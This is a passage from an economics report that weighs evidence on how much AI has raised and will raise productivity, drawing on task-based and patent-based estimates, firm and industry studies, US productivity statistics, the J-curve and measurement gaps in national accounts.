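Overlapping groups of OECD economists produced four of the studies in the table, and most of the others use Acemoglu's formula or a similar one, so the estimates are not fully independent. If experiments overstate how much time AI saves in ordinary work, most of these estimates are too high. The patent paper's historical finding comes from a different type of data, so it is a useful check on them even if the paper's long-run figure is uncertain.

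### What tasks and patents each leave out

Task-based estimates include gains from imported AI, which patent counts miss. If a Portuguese accounting firm saves hundreds of hours a year with an American language model, the task method counts those hours. The method can also reflect what AI can do now, and it identifies the jobs and industries where the savings should appear, so researchers can later check whether they did.

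However, the formula counts only savings on work that people already do. Before the bottle factory bought its inspection camera, its inspectors might have checked one bottle in a hundred. The camera checks all of them. The formula includes the inspectors' wages, but not the value of finding cracks in the other 99 bottles, because no one was doing that work. It also leaves out any fuel that AI saves in a glass furnace, because it counts only savings on labor. A regression of output on patents can pick up both gains if the statistics record them.

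New industries and faster scientific discovery are a larger omission. Misch and colleagues say that Acemoglu's model is unsuitable for estimating either. Bontadini and colleagues partly address this by separating innovation from the rest of production. In their framework, AI makes innovation itself more productive, and other companies then use more software, designs and other intangible assets. A formula based on existing tasks includes the time researchers save but not the later benefits of their discoveries.

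How much this omission matters by 2030 is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues include faster research in their model and find that it adds well under 1% to labor productivity, even in the extreme scenario. Research still depends on physical work such as running laboratory experiments, and new ideas accumulate slowly. They consider this result a lower bound because their model omits some of the ways better AI speeds up AI development. The effect could be much larger over the longer period that "in the long run" implies. A patent-based estimate includes the effect of faster research only to the extent that AI inventions led to other useful inventions before 2018.

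A patent regression uses measured output, so it already reflects the obstacles between an invention and higher output, such as failed projects, slow managers and unused time. A task-based estimate has to account for these obstacles in its inputs, and omitting any of them makes the estimate too high. The task method has much stronger causal evidence because it uses experiments rather than a correlation between patents and output, but the experiments don't measure how much of the gain on a task carries through to national output.

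The 3.8% and a task-based estimate overlap, so adding them would count some gains twice. If a company patents an AI system that drafts insurance letters, the patent contributes to one estimate and the clerks' saved time to the other, even though both reflect the same saving for the insurer.

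## What productivity data since 2017 show

The IMF paper's historical estimate ends in 2017, when few companies used AI. Economists have since studied thousands of companies that built or bought it, and they have almost nine more years of national statistics. The evidence is better for companies than for whole economies because researchers can compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't.

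### Companies that build AI

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures a company's investment in AI by how many of its employees have AI skills, from machine learning to AI agents, and examines whether companies that added such employees became more productive. Long (2026), in *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point*, gives the results for 2018 to 2024. When a company's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more (a typical distance from the average), its sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more over the six years and its total factor productivity (TFP) grew 7.5 points more, or about one extra point a year.

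Acquisitions, offshoring, the pandemic and earlier productivity trends did not explain the result. The check on earlier trends is the most useful because it makes it less likely that the companies hiring more AI staff were those whose productivity was already rising faster. But a company with a promising new product may recruit machine learning engineers and then grow because of the product. Some of the extra sales may also come from competitors, so economists can't add up these gains to get a national figure.

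Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to organization capital, the knowledge a company builds about how to do its work. A delivery company, for example, learns which routes its planning software gets wrong. Based on their descriptions, 58% of AI jobs help build this knowledge, compared with 31% of other jobs.

Babina and colleagues found no link between AI investment and productivity in the previous decade. This seems to conflict with the IMF paper's historical estimate, which covers part of the same period. The two findings could both be right, because the IMF paper uses patents, which measure invention, while Babina and colleagues measure staff. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that data on inventing AI and data on using it can lead to different conclusions. Still, if AI staff did little for their own employers' productivity before about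 2018, it is more likely that AI patents in those years were partly a proxy for other computing.

### Companies that use AI

Most companies buy AI instead of developing it. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, studied more than 12,000 companies outside finance in the European Union and the United States. Productive companies are more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers used an instrument, assigning each European company the adoption rate of similar American companies, which its own performance can't influence. They found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4% without reducing employment. The instrument has the same weakness as one based on foreign patents, because a worldwide boom, say in chip equipment, could raise both American adoption and European productivity.

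The 4% is the gain for a company that adopts AI, so it can't be compared directly with the IMF paper's 3.8%, which is for a whole economy. If adopters employ half of all workers and are otherwise typical, the direct gain for the economy is 2%. To reach 3.8% this way, companies with 95% of all workers would have to adopt AI. Even that might not be enough, because the gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large companies. But the AI that companies buy keeps improving, so a later study could find a gain of more than 4%.

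Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and reached a different conclusion. The executives reported productivity gains, largest in finance and high-skill services, but these did not come mainly from capital deepening. In a later version of the paper, Baslandze and colleagues suggest that companies mostly rent their AI. A law firm that pays a monthly fee for a language model owns no new equipment, while the data center that runs the model belongs to someone else. A country can therefore have a lot of capital deepening from AI even if the typical user has hardly any. (The survey also relies on executives' own estimates, and people who have just spent money on AI have a reason to see benefits.)

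*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee at large American companies from 2016 to 2025. This is only weak evidence against an effect. By 2025, 21% of these companies had integrated AI deeply, and about two thirds of those were in the technology sector. That leaves around 35 deep adopters in other industries, too few to reliably detect a 4% gain when revenue per employee changes so much for other reasons.

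### American industries and states

In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) used records covering essentially all American employers. They measured how exposed the occupations in each industry and state were to AI, and compared how output changed in more and less exposed industries and states once AI tools became available. Starting in 2021, output rose by 7% for each standard deviation of exposure.

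Employment grew by 4% where AI probably needs to work with a person, and did not change significantly where AI can do tasks by itself. If the 7% rise in output applied equally to both kinds of work, output per worker rose by about 3% where AI needs a person and by about 7% where it doesn't.

The result holds when the researchers allow for anything that affected a whole state or industry in a given year, such as an oil boom in Texas or a change in interest rates that helped banks everywhere. The main weakness is that exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone used it. The timing is also suspicious, because Johnston and Makridis connect 2021 with the arrival of AI tools for businesses, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until late 2022. Many of the exposed jobs are office jobs that people started doing from home during the pandemic. If the most exposed workforces in an industry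 also switched most to remote work, Johnston and Makridis may be crediting AI with some of the effects of that switch.

### From time saved to output

AI can speed up a task much more than it raises output. The clearest case is Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of software, which found that coding activity rose by as much as 180% but releases rose by only 30%. This can happen even if none of the extra code is wasted. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The other 64% takes as long as before, so a release takes 77% of the original time, and the team can produce 30% more releases.

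The same problem affects the estimate by Fan and Nguyen that AI now saves time worth 3.4% of GDP, which is a labor cost and not a gain in output. Take an accountant who costs her employer $60 an hour and saves five hours a week with AI. The labor cost of that time is $300, whatever happens to the five hours:

| What happens to the five hours | Total output | Output per hour | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
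| She does other work worth $60 an hour | Up by $300 | Up | Up |
| She goes home early | Unchanged | Up | Unchanged |
| She stays at her desk and does nothing useful | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The firm needs fewer accountants, and those it lets go find no other work | Unchanged | Up | Up |

The IMF paper's 3.8% is a gain in labor productivity, so it belongs in the last two columns of the table. The 3.4% is the same in every row. It is a gross figure, because the labor cost of the saved time excludes the cost of running the AI.

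The 3.4% may be too high even as a measure of time. Pay and benefits make up a little over half of GDP in many rich countries, so 3.4% of GDP is about 6% of what employers spend on labor. That is equivalent to every worker saving two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. According to a Gallup survey that Baily and colleagues cite, half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. If daily users accounted for all the savings, they would be saving almost half their working time, or somewhat less if they are paid more than average.

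### Faster productivity growth in the United States

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures output per hour every quarter. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 2020. The preliminary figure, released a month earlier, was 3.6%, so it would be a mistake to conclude much from one quarter. Growth over the past year was 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has averaged 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

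That difference has lifted output per hour about 5.4% above what the old growth rate would have produced. This is more than the IMF paper's long-run maximum, but AI can't have caused all of it, because part of the rise came before many businesses used AI. The pandemic also caused a large rise and fall in measured productivity, which Syverson considers mostly a statistical effect of which businesses were open and how busy they were. Syverson dates the lasting improvement from mid-2022. Investment in AI was still small then, and people were changing jobs and starting businesses at higher rates, so AI was probably not the only initial cause, though it could be contributing now.

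Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, divided American growth in output per hour into its sources. Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used data for the business sector:

| Percentage points a year | 2005 to 2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker and utilization | About 0.7 | 1.3 |
| TFP | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Workers' skills and experience (the remainder) | About 0.3 | 0.5 |
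| Growth in output per hour | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Utilization is how intensively companies use their existing staff and equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is meant to capture better technology, explains only 0.2 percentage points of the one-point acceleration. TFP grew by 2% a year during the computer and internet boom of 1996 to 2004.

International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reported this research in October and concluded that much of the improvement may have little to do with AI. That conclusion is reasonable for the gains from utilization, which tends to fall back when business slows, but less so for the gains from investment, which includes the servers and software that companies buy for AI. Li's figures combine the two, so they can't show how much of the 1.3 points came from AI.

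AI has already raised American output per hour by roughly 3.2% if it caused the entire acceleration in labor productivity since early 2023, or by roughly 0.65% if it caused only the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

### How much of the growth is due to AI

Bontadini and colleagues make the strongest case that AI's effect already appears in productivity statistics. They attribute half of American productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research. In an earlier draft, they divide this contribution into two parts. The production effect is the gain from making software more efficiently, multiplied by the size of the software industry. The use effect comes from other companies giving their workers more and better software. Li's method would attribute the use effect to capital and the production effect to total factor productivity, so the two studies conflict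 less than their conclusions suggest.

They treat this as the effect of AI partly because machine learning has changed how people make software, and partly because the acceleration started around 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. But most of the software companies bought between 2017 and 2024 was not AI. Online payments and video meetings spread quickly in those years, especially during the pandemic. The comparison period, 2012 to 2017, was also unusually weak.

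In the United States, software contributed about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth before 2017 and 1 point afterwards. If AI had caused all of this 0.6-point increase, it would have raised output per hour by 4.3% by 2024, which is above the IMF paper's long-run maximum of 3.8%. If AI had caused a fifth of the increase, the gain would be about 0.8%. Either the paper's maximum is too low for the United States, or a good part of software's contribution has nothing to do with AI.

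In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity has improved more in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the change in the national productivity figure. A small number of industries produced most of the gains since late 2022.

Syverson compared how much each industry's contribution to national growth rose after 2019 with the share of its companies using AI in 2025. The relationship was positive but weak enough to be due to chance. It was more than twice as strong without retail, which became much more productive while using little AI. Syverson acknowledges that leaving out an inconvenient industry is risky with so few to compare. Li looked at the four industries that use AI most and found a larger rise in contribution than elsewhere in professional services, but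 not in information, finance or education.

These comparisons depend on surveys with very different estimates of how many companies use AI. Baily and colleagues cite a Census Bureau figure of about 17% of American companies in March 2026 and a McKinsey figure of 88% in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys companies of all sizes, most of them small, while McKinsey's sample includes many large corporations. A company that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter and one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI may both count as users, which makes the link between AI use and productivity look weaker than it is.

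In April 2026, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, told reporters that AI's productivity gains were not yet visible in the data for whole economies (IANS, 2026). Silvana Tenreyro, who now holds the post, said on October 13 that she had not yet seen productivity gains from AI, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). AI is visible in spending, however. IMF economists believe the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage from higher oil and gas prices, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

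Tenreyro's statement is consistent with the studies of companies. If AI raises productivity by 4% at companies that employ a tenth of a country's workers, the national gain is 0.4%, which is too small to detect in the national figures.

### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics may also understate the gains from a new technology in its early years. Firms spend money on training and reorganization before they see the benefits. Syverson says this makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because its graph dips before it rises.

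Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million worth of services a year. For one year, 10 of them stop serving customers and redesign the company's work around AI, so output falls to $9 million. If those 10 people had built an office, statisticians would have counted it as output, but they don't count a better-organized company. The following year all 100 are back with customers, and the redesign has raised output to $10.5 million:

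| | Measured output per worker | Output per worker if the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| During the redesign | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Afterwards | $105,000 | $105,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by almost 17%. The real gain is 5%.

TFP has another error in the later years, because the company is using an asset that its accounts don't include. Suppose the redesign was worth $1 million and has to earn $300,000 a year to cover its cost and a normal return. Then $300,000 of the extra $500,000 is a return on that investment, and the true gain in TFP is 2%, not 5%. Some of the TFP gain that Babina and colleagues found may also be a return on organization capital. Labor productivity doesn't have this problem, because it compares output only with labor.

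In earlier work on other technologies, Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade, by a total of more than 10%.

The early losses can also be real. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. Companies that introduced AI became less productive at first and grew faster later. During the early period, they accumulated half-finished goods, invested in robots and cut staff, so the researchers concluded that adjusting was costly and that measurement error did not fully explain the losses. The later gains apply to companies that survived this period, and the average would be lower if it included those that did not.

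Manufacturing as a whole shows little sign of the productivity gains that many of the AI inventions of 2000 to 2017 should have brought to factories. BLS estimates that manufacturing output per hour has grown 0.3% a year since the end of 2019, barely faster than the 0.1% a year of the previous business cycle.

The J-curve is also hard to disprove, because it can explain slow growth as a sign that the gains are hidden and fast growth as a sign that they have arrived. American productivity is not in a visible dip at present. If companies' reorganization is hiding gains, true growth is even faster than the 2.5% a year that Li reports.

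### What national accounts miss

Besides reorganization, the accounts also miss some of the software that firms write for their own use. If AI helps a bank's programmers write 30% more software for the same pay, recorded investment hardly changes, because statisticians value such software by the programmers' pay. Any benefit appears later, when the software makes the bank more productive, as a rise in TFP with no obvious cause.

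Many countries measure the output of at least some public services by what they cost to provide. If AI saves a public school's teachers five hours a week and they spend the time with struggling pupils, the school costs the same, so its recorded output may not change. BLS leaves government out of its business-sector productivity figures, but a measure of productivity for the whole economy has to include it. GDP also leaves out household use of free chatbots, because it counts what people pay for.

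Measuring output by prices can understate or overstate productivity gains. If AI lets a translator deliver in one day instead of three for the same fee, the customer is better off but recorded output may not change. If a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot that gives customers worse service, its recorded productivity still rises.

These measurement gaps would hide a gain in growth only if they were widening. If the accounts have always missed 5% of output, they understate the level of output but still measure its growth rate correctly. AI could well be widening the gaps, since it is spreading fastest in services, which are hard to measure, but there is no good estimate of the size of this effect.

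### Telling a delay from an absence

The best evidence would come from following companies by the year they adopted AI. If gains are delayed, companies that started in 2023 should pull ahead of similar companies about two years before those that started in 2025. If the 2023 group is no more productive than similar companies by the end of the decade, a delay becomes hard to believe. Researchers would have to track companies that abandoned AI or closed, or they would see only the successes.

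The J-curve can explain a hidden productivity gain only if companies are also making investments that go unmeasured. Surveys could measure how many hours employees spend on training, testing and redesigning their work. If companies that use AI spend few hours this way, the J-curve can't explain why their productivity has barely changed.

TFP adjusted for utilization is the most informative figure for the whole economy, especially after the investment boom slows. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% probability that the United States is in a high-growth period based on labor productivity, but only 21% based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, the model again gave a higher probability based on labor productivity,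 and a boom in both measures followed, which is encouraging but is only one precedent.

AI could visibly affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, because the industry it improves is already large. Bontadini and colleagues note that making and delivering software accounts for about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam engine production did not reach that share until the 1860s, about a century after the technology first appeared.

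Economists also have to wait longer to detect a smaller effect. Suppose productivity growth varies around its trend by one percentage point from year to year, and economists know exactly what the trend would have been without AI. A gain of one point a year would be statistically clear after about four years. Georgieva's half a point, if it all appeared in productivity, would take 16 years. A gain of 3.8% spread over ten years adds only 0.37 points a year, which would take 29 years to detect, long after the gain was complete.
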